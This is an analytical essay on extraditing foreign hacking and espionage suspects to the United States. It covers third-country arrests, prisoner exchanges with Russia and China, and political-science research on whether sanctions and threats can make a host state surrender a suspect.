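If a suspect travels to a country that may extradite him to America, the local police can make a provisional arrest at America's request. He can then fight extradition in the courts, often for a year or more. He may also escape, as Artem Uss did. Italian police arrested Uss, the son of a Russian regional governor, at Milan's Malpensa airport in October 2022 on American charges that included smuggling military technology. A court let him wait under house arrest with an electronic tag. He fled in March 2023, the day after judges approved his extradition, and soon reappeared in Russia.

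Even after the courts approve extradition, the government of the country that arrested the suspect can refuse to sign the order, send him to another country that wants him, or trade him for a prisoner of its own. The United States has more influence with Italy or Thailand than with Russia, but those governments still make the final decision and have their own interests.

### Xu Zewei

Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese computer specialist, at Malpensa airport in July 2025 on American charges of hacking between February 2020 and June 2021. KRIS TV's *Chinese national extradited to the US to face charges* describes a nine-count indictment that accuses him of stealing COVID-19 research from American universities and later joining attacks on Microsoft's email servers by a Chinese group called Hafnium. He allegedly worked for Powerock, a company in Shanghai, and reported to officers of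 the Ministry of State Security's bureau there.

Xu's lawyer said he was the victim of mistaken identity, and his family said he was just a technician at an information company. The Italian courts could consider the claim of mistaken identity, but the claim about his job was mainly a matter for the American trial.

A top Italian court allowed the extradition in April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Italy extradites suspected Chinese hacker wanted by US authorities*, and Italy handed the suspect over later that month. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "fabricating charges through political manipulation". It urged Italy to correct its mistake and avoid becoming an American accomplice. The protest came too late to affect the outcome, but it may have been partly meant for the next government that receives such a request.

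Xu appeared in court in Houston on 27 April. The judge set initial dates of 30 April for a detention hearing and 6 July for a jury trial, according to court documents described in RIA Novosti's *Обвиняемый в кибершпионаже китаец предстанет перед судом в Хьюстоне* (2026). He was in custody awaiting trial as of the latest reports, from that spring. Three of the charges carry up to 20 years in prison each.

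His alleged partner, Zhang Yu, remained at large. Brett Leatherman of the FBI warned China's other hacking contractors that those "who do the same face the same risk", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Alleged Chinese hacker extradited to US over cyberattacks targeting COVID-19 research*. But contractors can heed this warning by staying in China, where they can continue hacking.

### Luring Xu Yanjun to Belgium

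The FBI tried to draw Xu Yanjun (no known relation to Xu Zewei) abroad instead of waiting for him to plan a trip. He was an officer in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, and he recruited experts from foreign aviation companies. In 2017 he arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. GE and the FBI found out, and the engineer agreed to keep in touch with him under the FBI's direction.

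Xu asked for technical information and then for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. The engineer sent him a list that GE had prepared for the purpose. When the engineer mentioned an upcoming business trip to Europe, Xu agreed to meet there. Belgian police arrested Xu in Brussels on 1 April 2018, and Belgium extradited him that October. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him of attempted economic espionage and other offences in November 2021, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years.

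The Justice Department described Xu as the first Chinese intelligence officer to be extradited to the United States for trial. Serving officers are usually out of reach, but Xu was in Belgium because his job was to recruit people in person and the FBI could offer him something he badly wanted. This method would be much harder to use against a military hacker who never has to leave his office.

### Seleznev and Klyushin

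Police in the Maldives detained Seleznev at an airport in July 2014, as he was leaving after a holiday. The country had no extradition treaty with the United States, so he may have thought it was safe. The authorities handed him to American Secret Service agents, who flew him to Guam, an American territory. Seleznev's father, a member of the Duma, and the Russian foreign ministry both called this a kidnapping.

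The complaint about the procedure was reasonable, since no court in the Maldives had reviewed an extradition request. But the complaint made little difference in the United States, where the Supreme Court has held since *Ker v. Illinois* in 1886 that courts can generally try a defendant even if the government brought him there irregularly. A jury convicted Seleznev in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to 27 years the next spring. Prosecutors put the losses from his crimes at no less than $169 million.

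Vladislav Klyushin owned a Moscow technology company that worked for the Russian government. Swiss police arrested him in March 2021 when he landed in Switzerland for a skiing holiday. Prosecutors accused him and his associates of stealing companies' financial results before publication and making about $93 million by trading on them. One of his co-defendants, who stayed in Russia, was among the twelve GRU officers charged over the 2016 election.

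Switzerland extradited Klyushin in December 2021, and an American court sentenced him to nine years in 2023. The charges concerned securities fraud, but he was well connected and had a colleague from military intelligence, so Russia had reasons unrelated to the fraud to want him back.

### Obrezko and the extraditions of 2026

Denis Obrezko, a programmer from the Samara region, had once worked for the FSB. Thai police arrested him in Phuket on 6 November 2025 and seized a laptop, a phone and a cryptocurrency wallet from his hotel room, according to Radio Svoboda's *Грозит 10 лет тюрьмы. Россиянин подозревается в кибератаках в ЕС и США*. Thailand later extradited him, and he first appeared in court in Boston in June 2026.

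The FBI says Obrezko helped a group called Void Blizzard, which collects emails in bulk from organisations of interest to the Russian government. The group is also blamed, under a different name, for a 2024 break-in at the Dutch national police that may have exposed the contact details of all 64,000 employees. iTnews' *US charges suspected Russian hacker with facilitating cyber campaign* reports that the FBI had identified at least 11 American companies among the victims and believed there were many more. Agents linked Obrezko to cryptocurrency payments for a server and a web address used in the attacks. He has pleaded not guilty and faces up to ten years in prison.

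Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* calls the case unusual partly because arrests of Russian hackers abroad have become relatively rare over the past five years. They were once common enough for the Kremlin to accuse the United States of "hunting" Russians. This is a reporter's judgment, not a count. If it is right, there could be several reasons. The pandemic stopped most travel for a time, European countries restricted flights and visas for Russians after the invasion of Ukraine, and hackers had seen what happened to Seleznev and Klyushin. Fewer arrests could therefore mean that suspects are staying at home and that confinement is working.

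The number may be rising again. Thailand, Georgia and Cyprus each extradited a Russian to the United States between June and September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). The charges ranged from bank fraud to hacking government bodies. Apart from Obrezko's, the best-documented case is that of Searzhudin Aktulaev, whom Cypriot police arrested in May 2025 and Cyprus extradited fifteen months later. *Russian Man Extradited Over Malware Campaign Targeting Freelancers* (Mascellino, 2026) describes charges that he and others used about 255 fake accounts to send malware to some 80,000 users of a website for freelance workers.

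The alleged crimes took place in 2016 and 2017, so Aktulaev had gone almost eight years without an arrest. A long wait gives prosecutors more chances to catch a suspect, since a single risky trip can be enough. But by the time they catch him, his victims may have long since stopped caring, and the hackers he worked with may have moved on to other methods.

### Russia's countermeasures

The simplest countermeasure is to tell people to stay at home. In September 2013 the Russian foreign ministry advised citizens who suspected that American police wanted them not to travel abroad, especially to countries with US extradition treaties, and it repeated the warning in later years. This was odd advice from a foreign ministry, because it helped suspected criminals avoid arrest, but the ministry presented the arrests as an abuse of American power. Russia's consul general in New York, Alexei Markov,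 made the same complaint in 2026, saying the United States had ignored existing channels for legal cooperation and seized a Russian citizen abroad, according to *Россиянина экстрадировали из Таиланда в США по делу о хакерских атаках* (2026). A request through those channels would have gone to Moscow, where Article 61 protected Obrezko from extradition.

Russia sometimes files its own extradition request after a suspect is arrested in another country. Under the Council of Europe's convention, a country with two requests must consider, among other things, how serious each offence is, where it took place, which request came first and the suspect's nationality. Politics can easily influence how the country weighs these factors. The suspect often agrees to go to Russia because he will be safe from the United States there.

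In 2016, Czech police arrested Yevgeny Nikulin, whom the United States accused of hacking LinkedIn and other companies. Russia then requested his extradition over an online theft of a few thousand dollars in 2009. The Russian charge was far less serious than the American one, and Russia had shown little interest in it until his arrest. A Prague court found that he could lawfully be extradited to either country, and in 2018 the justice minister chose the United States.

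The dispute over Alexander Vinnik lasted longer. Greek police arrested him in 2017 on American charges that his cryptocurrency exchange, BTC-e, had laundered billions of dollars. Russia and France also requested his extradition. Greece sent him first to France, where a court sentenced him to five years for money laundering, and he did not reach the United States until August 2022. Russia's request failed, but the competing requests delayed the American case by years.

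### The arrest of Aleksandr Ermakov

On 28 June 2026, Armenian border officers stopped a Russian tourist named Aleksandr Ermakov at Yerevan airport. The United States wanted a man of that name over attacks by the ransomware group REvil. According to The Hacker News, the detainee's lawyers say he is Aleksandr Yuryevich Ermakov, a former prison-service lawyer from Omsk who speaks no English.

American authorities reportedly want Aleksandr Gennadievich Ermakov, whom Australia, the United States and Britain sanctioned in January 2024 over the theft of 9.7 million records from the Australian health insurer Medibank. A Moscow court had already convicted him of helping to write ransomware and sentenced him to two years of restricted freedom, which barred him from leaving Russia.

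Russians have a patronymic, a middle name taken from the father's first name, which helps distinguish people with the same first name and surname. The Australian and British sanctions lists include Ermakov's, but the American list does not. The defence suspects that the American paperwork also left it out and that an automated check matched the wrong man. The Interpol notice is not public, so this is unconfirmed. Officers reportedly showed the tourist a photograph from his own social media page, which suggests that somebody had looked him up before the arrest and makes a purely automatic error a little less likely.

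Much of the information comes from Russian news outlets, three of which belong to the same media group, and Russia has an obvious interest in a story about Americans seizing an innocent tourist. Still, fingerprints or full passport details should easily settle the question of identity, and one of the lawyers said the authorities had produced neither.

Armenia's justice ministry was considering on 20 July whether to extradite Ermakov to the United States, according to PanARMENIAN.Net's *Минюст Армении рассматривает экстрадицию гражданина России Ермакова в США*. The next day his brother said the detention might be extended by 60 days, according to RIA Novosti's *Россиянину Ермакову могут продлить арест в Армении на 60 дней* (2026). The case was still undecided in the latest reports. If the defence is right that he is not the wanted man, Armenia had by then held an innocent person for more than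 three weeks, and the actual suspect was at home in Russia, serving a mild sentence.

A mistake like this is more likely when the host state does not cooperate. American investigators could ordinarily ask the police in the suspect's own country for his fingerprints and recent photographs. Here they would have had to ask Russia, which would probably have warned him.

### Who went home in the exchanges

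Even after an American court has sentenced a suspect, Russia or China can get him back by offering prisoners in exchange. The largest recent exchange took place in Turkey on 1 August 2024, when sixteen people went to the West and eight to Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the deal centred on Vladimir Putin's strong desire to recover Vadim Krasikov, who was serving a life sentence in Germany for murdering Zelimkhan Khangoshvili in Berlin.

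Seleznev and Klyushin went home with him, as did Vadim Konoshchenok, whom Estonia had extradited to the United States on smuggling charges. The other four were alleged Russian spies: Artem Dultsev and Anna Dultseva, a married couple held in Slovenia; Mikhail Mikushin, held in Norway; and Pavel Rubtsov, held in Poland. Russia and its ally Belarus released three Americans, five Germans and eight Russian political prisoners, the best known of whom was Vladimir Kara-Murza, an opposition politician serving a 25-year sentence. The Americans were the journalists Evan Gershkovich and Alsu Kurmasheva and a former marine, Paul Whelan.

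China got back Xu Yanjun that November, along with Ji Chaoqun, whom Xu's branch of the ministry had used as an agent in Chicago, and Jin Shanlin, whose conviction was unrelated to espionage. In return China freed three Americans, Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung. Swidan had been in prison since 2012 on drug charges, and the other two had been convicted of spying. On the same day the United States softened its travel warning for China.

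In February 2025 Russia released Marc Fogel, an American teacher serving fourteen years for bringing a small amount of medical marijuana into the country. In exchange, the United States released Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty and was awaiting sentencing. Two months later Russia freed Ksenia Karelina, a dual citizen convicted of treason for donating about $50 to a charity that helped Ukraine. The United States freed Arthur Petrov in return, whom Cyprus had extradited to the United States over exports of electronics to the Russian military.

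| Exchange | Returned to Russia or China (time held) | Released in return (time held) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Vadim Krasikov (almost 5 years), Roman Seleznev (10 years), Vladislav Klyushin (3 years 4 months) and five others | Evan Gershkovich (16 months), Paul Whelan (5 years 7 months), Alsu Kurmasheva (9 months), Vladimir Kara-Murza (2 years 3 months) and twelve others |
| November 2024 | Xu Yanjun (6 years 7 months), Ji Chaoqun (6 years 2 months) and one other | Mark Swidan (12 years), Kai Li (8 years), John Leung (3 years 7 months) |
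| February 2025 | Alexander Vinnik (7 years 6 months) | Marc Fogel (3 years 6 months) |
| April 2025 | Arthur Petrov (1 year 7 months) | Ksenia Karelina (1 year 2 months) |
| January 2026 | Daniil Kasatkin (6 months) | Laurent Vinatier (1 year 7 months) |

Police in third countries had arrested everyone named in the middle column except Krasikov and Ji. Without those arrests, the United States would have had far fewer prisoners to offer.

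The exchanges cut some punishments much more than others. Seleznev served ten years, less than half his sentence but still a long time for a non-violent crime. Klyushin served little more than a third of his sentence, counting his time in Switzerland. Putin greeted the returning prisoners at the airport in August 2024 and promised them state medals, according to Puck, an American news site. The Kremlin acknowledged the next day that Krasikov worked for the FSB.

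### When the third country makes its own trade

The suspect in the January 2026 exchange never reached the United States. French police arrested Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, at Charles de Gaulle airport in June 2025 at the request of the United States, which suspected him of helping a ransomware gang. He denied it. A Paris court approved his extradition, but the prime minister never signed the order, according to Anews' *Russia exchanges jailed French academic for basketball player held in Paris* (2026). France sent him home instead, and Russia freed Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher.

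Vinatier worked for a Swiss organisation that mediates in conflicts. Russia had held him in prison since June 2024 for failing to register as a "foreign agent", and he faced a new espionage charge carrying up to 20 years, according to ČT24's *Rusko si s Francií vyměnilo odsouzeného Francouze za zatčeného Rusa*. The exchange was attractive to France, which recovered an innocent citizen and gave up a man accused of crimes against Americans, but the United States lost its defendant and got nothing in return.

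Israel had faced a similar choice in 2019. It was holding Aleksei Burkov, a Russian wanted in the United States for running a website that sold stolen card numbers, when Russia sentenced Naama Issachar, an Israeli-American, to seven and a half years in prison over less than ten grams of cannabis. Russia suggested a swap. Israel extradited Burkov anyway, and Putin pardoned Issachar two months later. Around that time, Israel took steps to give Russia control of a disputed church property in Jerusalem, which many Israelis believed it offered in place of Burkov to secure her release.

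These cases show a weakness in third-country arrests. Russia may be unable to intimidate the United States into releasing a suspect, but it can arrest a citizen of the country that is holding him. To extradite the suspect, an ally must then put an American prosecution ahead of freeing its own citizen, which France was unwilling to do.

### Do exchanges reward hostage-taking?

Critics think the exchanges encourage Russia to seize more foreigners. The New Statesman (2024) argues that Putin takes hostages because he has learned that it works. Russia arrested Gershkovich less than four months after trading the American basketball player Brittney Griner for Viktor Bout, an arms dealer whom Thai police had arrested in 2008. Borogan and Soldatov, two Russian investigative journalists, predicted before the 2024 exchange that the Kremlin would fill a new "bank of hostages" with Westerners.

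The timing of Gershkovich's arrest suggests, but does not prove, that the Griner deal caused it. Russia had reportedly asked for Krasikov during the talks over Griner and been refused, so it already had a reason to look for a more valuable American. It had also arrested Whelan in 2018, years before either exchange. The critics' general point is stronger. Russia obtained a convicted murderer by releasing people, most of whom it should never have imprisoned, and Russian officials very likely learned from that.

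A second danger, thinks Baev (2024), a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, is that Russian operatives learned from the exchange that failure carried little risk, because there would always be more hostages to trade for them. This fits Krasikov, whose release Putin worked hard to secure, but it fits hackers less well. Seleznev waited ten years and Nikulin was never exchanged, so a Russian hacker who travels to a country like Thailand cannot know whether his government would trade an American prisoner for him.

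The main counterargument is that the United States needs something to trade. According to an account in Meduza (2025), a Russian news site based abroad, governments "take and trade each other's citizens" and the United States has had no choice but to do the same, with its allies' help. Refusing to trade would have left Gershkovich facing sixteen years in a penal colony. It might also have discouraged future arrests, but no American president has been willing to leave prisoners in Russia long enough to find out.

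This argument grew stronger in 2026, when Russia began releasing Americans without asking for any prisoners in return. It freed Robert Gilman, a former marine, in August, just before American negotiators arrived. In October it freed Stephen Hubbard, a 74-year-old teacher whom a Moscow court had sentenced to six years and ten months for allegedly fighting for Ukraine. The Insider's *Russia frees U.S. national Stephen Hubbard, convicted of fighting for Ukraine* (2026) reports that his release became known while Putin was meeting the American envoy Steve Witkoff. IBTimes UK's *US Citizen Stephen Hubbard Is Released by Russia* (2026) reports that Donald Trump said there had been no swap.

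An article in the American journal Foreign Affairs argues that Russia was hoping to trade prisoners for concessions over Ukraine and relief from sanctions, rather than for other prisoners. It cites Belarus, which freed 123 people in exchange for the US lifting sanctions on its potash, according to the summary in Novyny.LIVE's *Путін використовує іноземних в'язнів як валюту для зняття санкцій*. About 20 Americans were still in Russian prisons. UNIAN's *Путін створив "банк заручників" для тиску на США* reports that the article recommends going back to trading one person for another and keeping prisoners out of any negotiation about the war.

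If that reading is correct, releasing a convicted hacker may be one of the less harmful ways to free a hostage. By then the hacker has usually spent several years in custody and lost his anonymity, and prosecutors have already presented their evidence. Lifting sanctions, by contrast, would benefit the whole Russian state. But Foreign Affairs is inferring Russia's motive, and Trump's eagerness for a deal may alone explain the American concessions.

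The order of release also matters, because a government that releases its prisoner first has no guarantee that the other side will do the same, and no court to turn to if it doesn't. In August 2024 both sides handed over their prisoners at the same time and could check that nobody was missing. In the exchange of Fogel for Vinnik, Russia released Fogel first, and the United States kept its side of the bargain. Good Authority, a political science website, compares this exchange to a kidnapping in which one side has to trust the other after the first delivery.

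## What makes a host give in: costs, credibility and the record of sanctions

Russia let its Western prisoners go when it could get back people it wanted more. A government deciding whether to surrender a suspect makes a similar comparison, weighing what it would suffer by refusing against what it would lose by complying. Usually, though, the requesting state threatens harm instead of offering a prisoner in return. A simple inequality helps to explain why the same threat can work against one host and fail against another. Its numbers are invented, because nobody has measured these quantities for a real host.

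### A simple inequality

A host surrenders a suspect if

(p − q)·S + G > V + R

where

- S is the added harm that the requesting state threatens, on top of anything it is already doing,
- p is the chance that this harm falls if the host refuses,
- q is the chance that it falls even if the host complies,
- G is any reward for complying,
- V is the suspect's value to the host,
- and R is the cost of complying in precedent and prestige.

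If the host refuses, it expects to lose p·S. If it complies, it expects to lose q·S, plus V and R, minus the reward G. The host does better to surrender the suspect when the second total is smaller, and rearranging the terms gives the inequality. So the host responds to the gap between p and q, and if it expects the same punishment whatever it does, the size of the punishment makes no difference.

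For a Russian intelligence officer, V includes whatever he could tell a foreign court. R includes the fear that surrendering one suspect will bring more requests, and the embarrassment of giving way in public.

Three invented hosts show how this works. Each would lose 30 by surrendering the suspect, and nobody offers any of them a reward.

| Host | S | p | q | (p − q)·S | V + R | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
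| Weak | 100 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 70 | 30 | Complies |
| Economically central | 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 30 | Refuses |
| Heavily sanctioned | 15 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 30 | Refuses |

An economically central state is one whose trade or supplies others cannot cut off without seriously harming themselves. The central host in the table faces the same threatened harm as the weak one but doubts that it will happen. Promising to leave it alone if it complies would not be enough, since even with q at zero the pressure would reach only 20. The requesting state would also have to raise p above 0.4 or offer a reward worth more than 20.

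The heavily sanctioned host believes the threat, but it has little left to lose and expects to lose most of that even if it hands over the suspect, because the requesting state has other grievances against it. Even if punishment were certain and the promise completely reliable, the pressure would be only 15. Relief from existing sanctions, which counts as a reward, could still persuade the host, but it would have to be worth more than 28.5 if nothing else changed.

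### Why big threats are hard to believe

The chance p depends heavily on what the threatening state would lose. Sanctions stop trade that both sides wanted, so when a country's gas is banned, the seller loses income and the buyer loses gas. Suppose the requesting state would lose 40 by carrying out its threat and values the trial at 10. Once the host has refused, punishing it will not produce the suspect, so the requesting state has an obvious reason to let the matter drop. It may go ahead anyway to make its next threat believable, or because voters demand it, but the host can see that the requesting state would rather not.

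A larger threat can therefore produce less pressure. If the requesting state doubled S to 200 for the central host, but its own losses grew so much that p fell from 0.2 to 0.12, the pressure would fall from 10 to 4. The requesting state could do better by finding other suppliers first or by persuading other countries to share the cost.

The inequality treats a government as one person, although exporters and ordinary citizens may suffer from the sanctions while the security services decide what happens to the suspect. Lugovoi may have been able to implicate the people who decided his case.

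It also assumes that everyone knows the values of its terms. A requesting state can rarely tell how much a suspect knows, and the host has a strong incentive to exaggerate how much surrender would harm it. The terms are not independent either, because a public ultimatum raises R by making compliance look like submission, which is an argument for making demands privately.

Real hosts have more than two choices. They can threaten harm in return, for instance by arresting foreigners, or offer a smaller concession than handing over the suspect, as Russia did with the REvil arrests.

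### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known attempt to count how often sanctions succeed is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank. They examined 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador after a coup in 2000, and judged that sanctions had succeeded in about a third.

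Sanctions succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the goal was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner, and 30 per cent of the time for all other goals. Surrendering an ordinary criminal might count as modest, but surrendering an intelligence officer probably does not.

Sanctions also succeeded more often against friendly targets (46 per cent) than hostile ones (19 per cent). Even for modest goals, the success rate against hostile targets was only 13 per cent. Seven of the nine successes against hostile targets, including those in both world wars, involved military force or the threat of it.

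Hufbauer and colleagues also found that democracies gave way in 47 per cent of cases and autocracies in 28 per cent. "It is hard to bully a bully with economic measures," they wrote, though their more careful statistical tests only modestly supported the idea that the type of government matters.

These averages are a poor guide to China. In the typical case, the sanctioning side's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's. The success rate was much the same when the ratio was ten or less, but the US economy is far less than ten times the size of China's. Elliott, one of the co-authors, warns in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the cases are too varied to generalise from easily and that the statistical models fitted the outcomes only loosely.

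The political scientist Robert Pape thought the real success rate was far lower. His *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) re-examined an earlier edition of the same study, which had claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. That edition scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

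Pape's test was stricter. The target had to concede a significant part of the demand, it had to do so after the sanctions or the threat of them, and there could be no more credible explanation. He sorted the 40 claimed successes as follows:

- in 18, force or a foreign-backed coup had decided the outcome,
- in 8, the target had made no meaningful concession,
- 6 were commercial disputes,
- 3 were impossible to decide,
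- and 5 were real successes.

The first group included Hyderabad, a state that India blockaded in 1948 and then conquered in four days. The conquest, rather than the blockade, seems to explain the outcome. After Pape removed other cases that he thought did not belong in the study, he was left with 5 successes in 85, or 6 per cent.

Two of those five concerned prisoners. In 1933 the Soviet Union released six British nationals whom it had accused of spying, and in 1987 El Salvador agreed not to release three men convicted of murdering Americans. Pape doubted that sanctions were necessary in either case, because he found no evidence that either government wanted to do anything else. The Soviet Union was also giving up foreigners, as Russia has done in the recent prisoner exchanges. That is much easier than handing over one of its own officers.

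Elliott disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Pape's method can understate the effect of sanctions. When a target gave way soon after a military threat, he normally credited the threat, even if years of economic damage had helped. But his strictness suits extradition from Russia or China. Nobody is going to fight either country over a suspect, so a government judging what sanctions can achieve there has to exclude cases in which military force or threats produced the concession.

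Pape argues that sanctions have failed because modern states can withstand economic pressure. Nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, governments find substitutes for blocked goods and use smugglers, and rulers shift the losses onto people with little power. By his figures, Iraq lost 48 per cent of its national income for more than five years without giving in.

He expected sanctions to work best over minor issues that did not affect the target's territory, security or wealth, or its rulers' hold on power. For example, he thought an oil boycott might force Libya to surrender the Lockerbie suspects. Libya surrendered them two years later, under UN sanctions that did not include an oil boycott.

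### Why adversaries concede less

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) offers an explanation for the low success rate against hostile countries. A government that expects many more disputes with the state threatening it has to consider that, if it gives way now, its opponent may be stronger next time and will have learned that threats work. A friendly government expects few such disputes, so it can treat a concession as a single loss and compare it with the immediate cost of refusing. Hostility therefore makes R larger in the inequality.

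He contrasts Iraq after 1990 with Israel in 1991 and 1992. Iraq suffered the harshest sanctions of the century but kept its army in Kuwait. The United States only withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, and within about a year Israel had agreed to freeze new settlement building in the occupied territories.

The comparison is imperfect because Iraq had to abandon a conquest, a larger concession than Israel's, which was to stop building houses. Israel also agreed only after an election replaced the prime minister who had refused. But Drezner (1998) had already tested the idea statistically across many cases in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* and found strong support for it.

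The paradox in the title is that governments are most eager to threaten the countries least likely to give way. A government will accept higher costs to sanction an adversary, partly because it too is thinking about the next dispute. It threatens an ally only when sanctions would cost it little and hurt the ally a lot. This is discouraging for anyone who wants Russia to hand over a suspect. After years of sanctions, expulsions and war in Ukraine, Moscow has good reason to see a request from Washington or London as part of a long conflict.

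### Threats that worked and requests nobody made

Studies of sanctions can also suffer from selection bias, which occurs when the cases researchers count differ systematically from the ones they miss. If a government threatens ten countries with sanctions and six give way at once, it imposes sanctions only on the other four. If one of those four then gives way, a researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions finds one success in four, although seven of the ten countries gave way.

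Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that most successes should come at the threat stage, because a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin. The countries that end up under sanctions are mostly the stubborn ones, so counting only imposed sanctions makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

Later researchers collected data to test Drezner's expectation that most successes come before sanctions are imposed. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, describe 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. The target at least partly gave way in 27 per cent of all cases. If negotiated settlements also count as successes, and cases with no known final outcome are excluded, the success rate rises to 56 per cent. On that broader definition,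 45 per cent of successes came before anyone had imposed sanctions, which is a little short of the majority Drezner expected but too large a share for any study to leave out.

The higher rates need some caution because almost half of the cases were purely trade disputes, and a country's willingness to drop a tariff under pressure is little guide to whether it would hand over a spy. In a negotiated settlement, the state making the threat usually gives something up as well. *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, reports an academic consensus that sanctions produce some meaningful change in behaviour in about 40 per cent of cases, which is a much lower standard than the surrender of a suspect.

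Morgan and colleagues found that, on their strict definition of success, sanctions by several countries together succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for sanctions by one country alone. Cooperation may cause some of this difference, since it leaves the target with fewer alternative partners. But governments may also find it easier to agree to sanction weak or unpopular targets, which would have given in more often anyway.

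Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. Governments often make no demand when they expect a refusal, and Britain made none over Salisbury in 2018. A dataset of threats leaves out those cases, so it probably overstates what a government would achieve if it threatened every host that sheltered a suspect. None of these studies separates demands for the surrender of a suspect from other demands, so nobody can say what percentage of extradition threats succeed.

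### What nuclear weapons can and cannot do

Most statistical research on nuclear weapons and coercion is about whether the weapons help a state make demands, whereas a host such as Russia needs them to resist demands from others.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found that nuclear states' threats were no more likely to succeed than other states'. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, describes the data, which cover 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded something of another and threatened to use force if it refused. The data exclude threats that involved only sanctions.

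*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review from the Arms Control Association, reports that threats by nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for threats by other states. When only the threatening side had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent.

*Standoffs* gives three reasons. Nuclear weapons are not much use for seizing a disputed city or territory, since an attack could destroy it. Using them would also do the attacker enormous diplomatic and economic harm. And a state demanding that another change its policy is rarely fighting for its own survival, so few targets believe it would accept that harm.

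One of the chapter's examples is close to extradition. Iran held American hostages in Tehran from 1979 to 1981, and the American nuclear arsenal did not help free them. Nuclear weapons are especially ill-suited to recovering a particular person alive.

Other scholars think that nuclear weapons sometimes help. CNAS (2014) discusses Sechser and Fuhrmann's study alongside one by Matthew Kroenig, which found that states with larger arsenals tended to win nuclear crises. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a win. *Standoffs* objects that about 85 per cent of the crises in a dataset that such studies use contain no coercive threat at all. In one such crisis, in 1964, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to Congo to rescue hostages. The dataset records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union.

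Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures cover every military threat by a nuclear state, whether or not it mentioned nuclear weapons, so the two also examined 19 explicit nuclear threats separately, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly, a US Air Force journal. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found a 30 per cent success rate for nuclear compellence and argued that it works best when one side could do far more nuclear damage than the other. Neither the United States nor Russia has that advantage over the other. Nobody would believe that Britain might use a nuclear weapon to bring one murder suspect to trial, however large its advantage over the host.

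So nuclear weapons do not help a requesting state much. There is less research on whether they protect a host. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* reports that Sechser and Fuhrmann found nuclear states just as likely as others to make concessions in high-stakes confrontations. That suggests a government with nuclear weapons can still be pressured into concessions. But the finding is about confrontations between states, so it does not show how a nuclear state would respond to sanctions over a suspect.

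### The threats that an arsenal and a veto remove

Other governments do not even consider some options against a powerful host, such as invasion. Panama, a much weaker state, had no such protection. In February 1988 prosecutors in Florida charged its military ruler, Manuel Noriega, with drug offences. The United States gradually imposed sanctions to force him from power, then, as Hufbauer and colleagues describe, weakened them with exemptions to spare the Panamanian economy. The sanctions did not remove him, and American troops invaded in December 1989. Noriega surrendered within weeks, and a jury in Miami convicted him in 1992.

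No state would try this in Moscow, because a nuclear arsenal rules out invasion, air strikes and blockade as realistic threats. Those measures decided many of the supposed successes of sanctions. Without them, S in the inequality loses its largest component, and the requesting state has to rely on economic and diplomatic harm.

A nuclear arsenal does not rule out every use of force on a country's territory. In 2011 American commandos flew into nuclear-armed Pakistan and killed Osama bin Laden without asking the government's permission. But Pakistan received a great deal of American aid, its missiles could not reach the United States, and it did not claim to be protecting him. A raid to seize a GRU officer from his home in Moscow would be an attack on the Russian state.

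A permanent seat on the UN Security Council also protects a host from UN sanctions. The Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions, as it did against Libya over Lockerbie, but any of the five permanent members can veto the order. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully. This rule does not apply to votes on mandatory sanctions, so Russia and China can each veto UN sanctions against themselves.

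By August 1994, according to Pape, the UN Security Council had imposed mandatory sanctions on Rhodesia, South Africa, Iraq, the former Yugoslavia, Libya, Somalia, Liberia, Haiti, Rwanda and a rebel movement in Angola. None of these had a veto. Since then, the Council has repeatedly imposed sanctions on North Korea, which also has no permanent seat. North Korea's nuclear weapons have deterred invasion, but they did not prevent these sanctions.

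Without an order from the Council, each government decides for itself whether to join the sanctions. Some will stay out, and the host can trade with them, so the harm to the host is smaller and less certain. The states that do take part bear a larger share of the cost. A veto therefore lowers both S and p, even if nobody proposes a resolution.

### When the United States refuses

Russia and China are both powerful and authoritarian, so it is hard to tell which quality explains their refusals. The United States is a powerful democracy that normally allows the extradition of its own citizens, but it has protected people whom friendly democracies wanted to put on trial.

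In August 2019 Harry Dunn, a 19-year-old motorcyclist, died in a collision with a car outside a military base in central England. The driver, Anne Sacoolas, was the wife of an American official at the base and had been driving on the wrong side of the road. The United States claimed diplomatic immunity for her, and she flew home. British prosecutors charged her with causing death by dangerous driving, and Britain requested her extradition.

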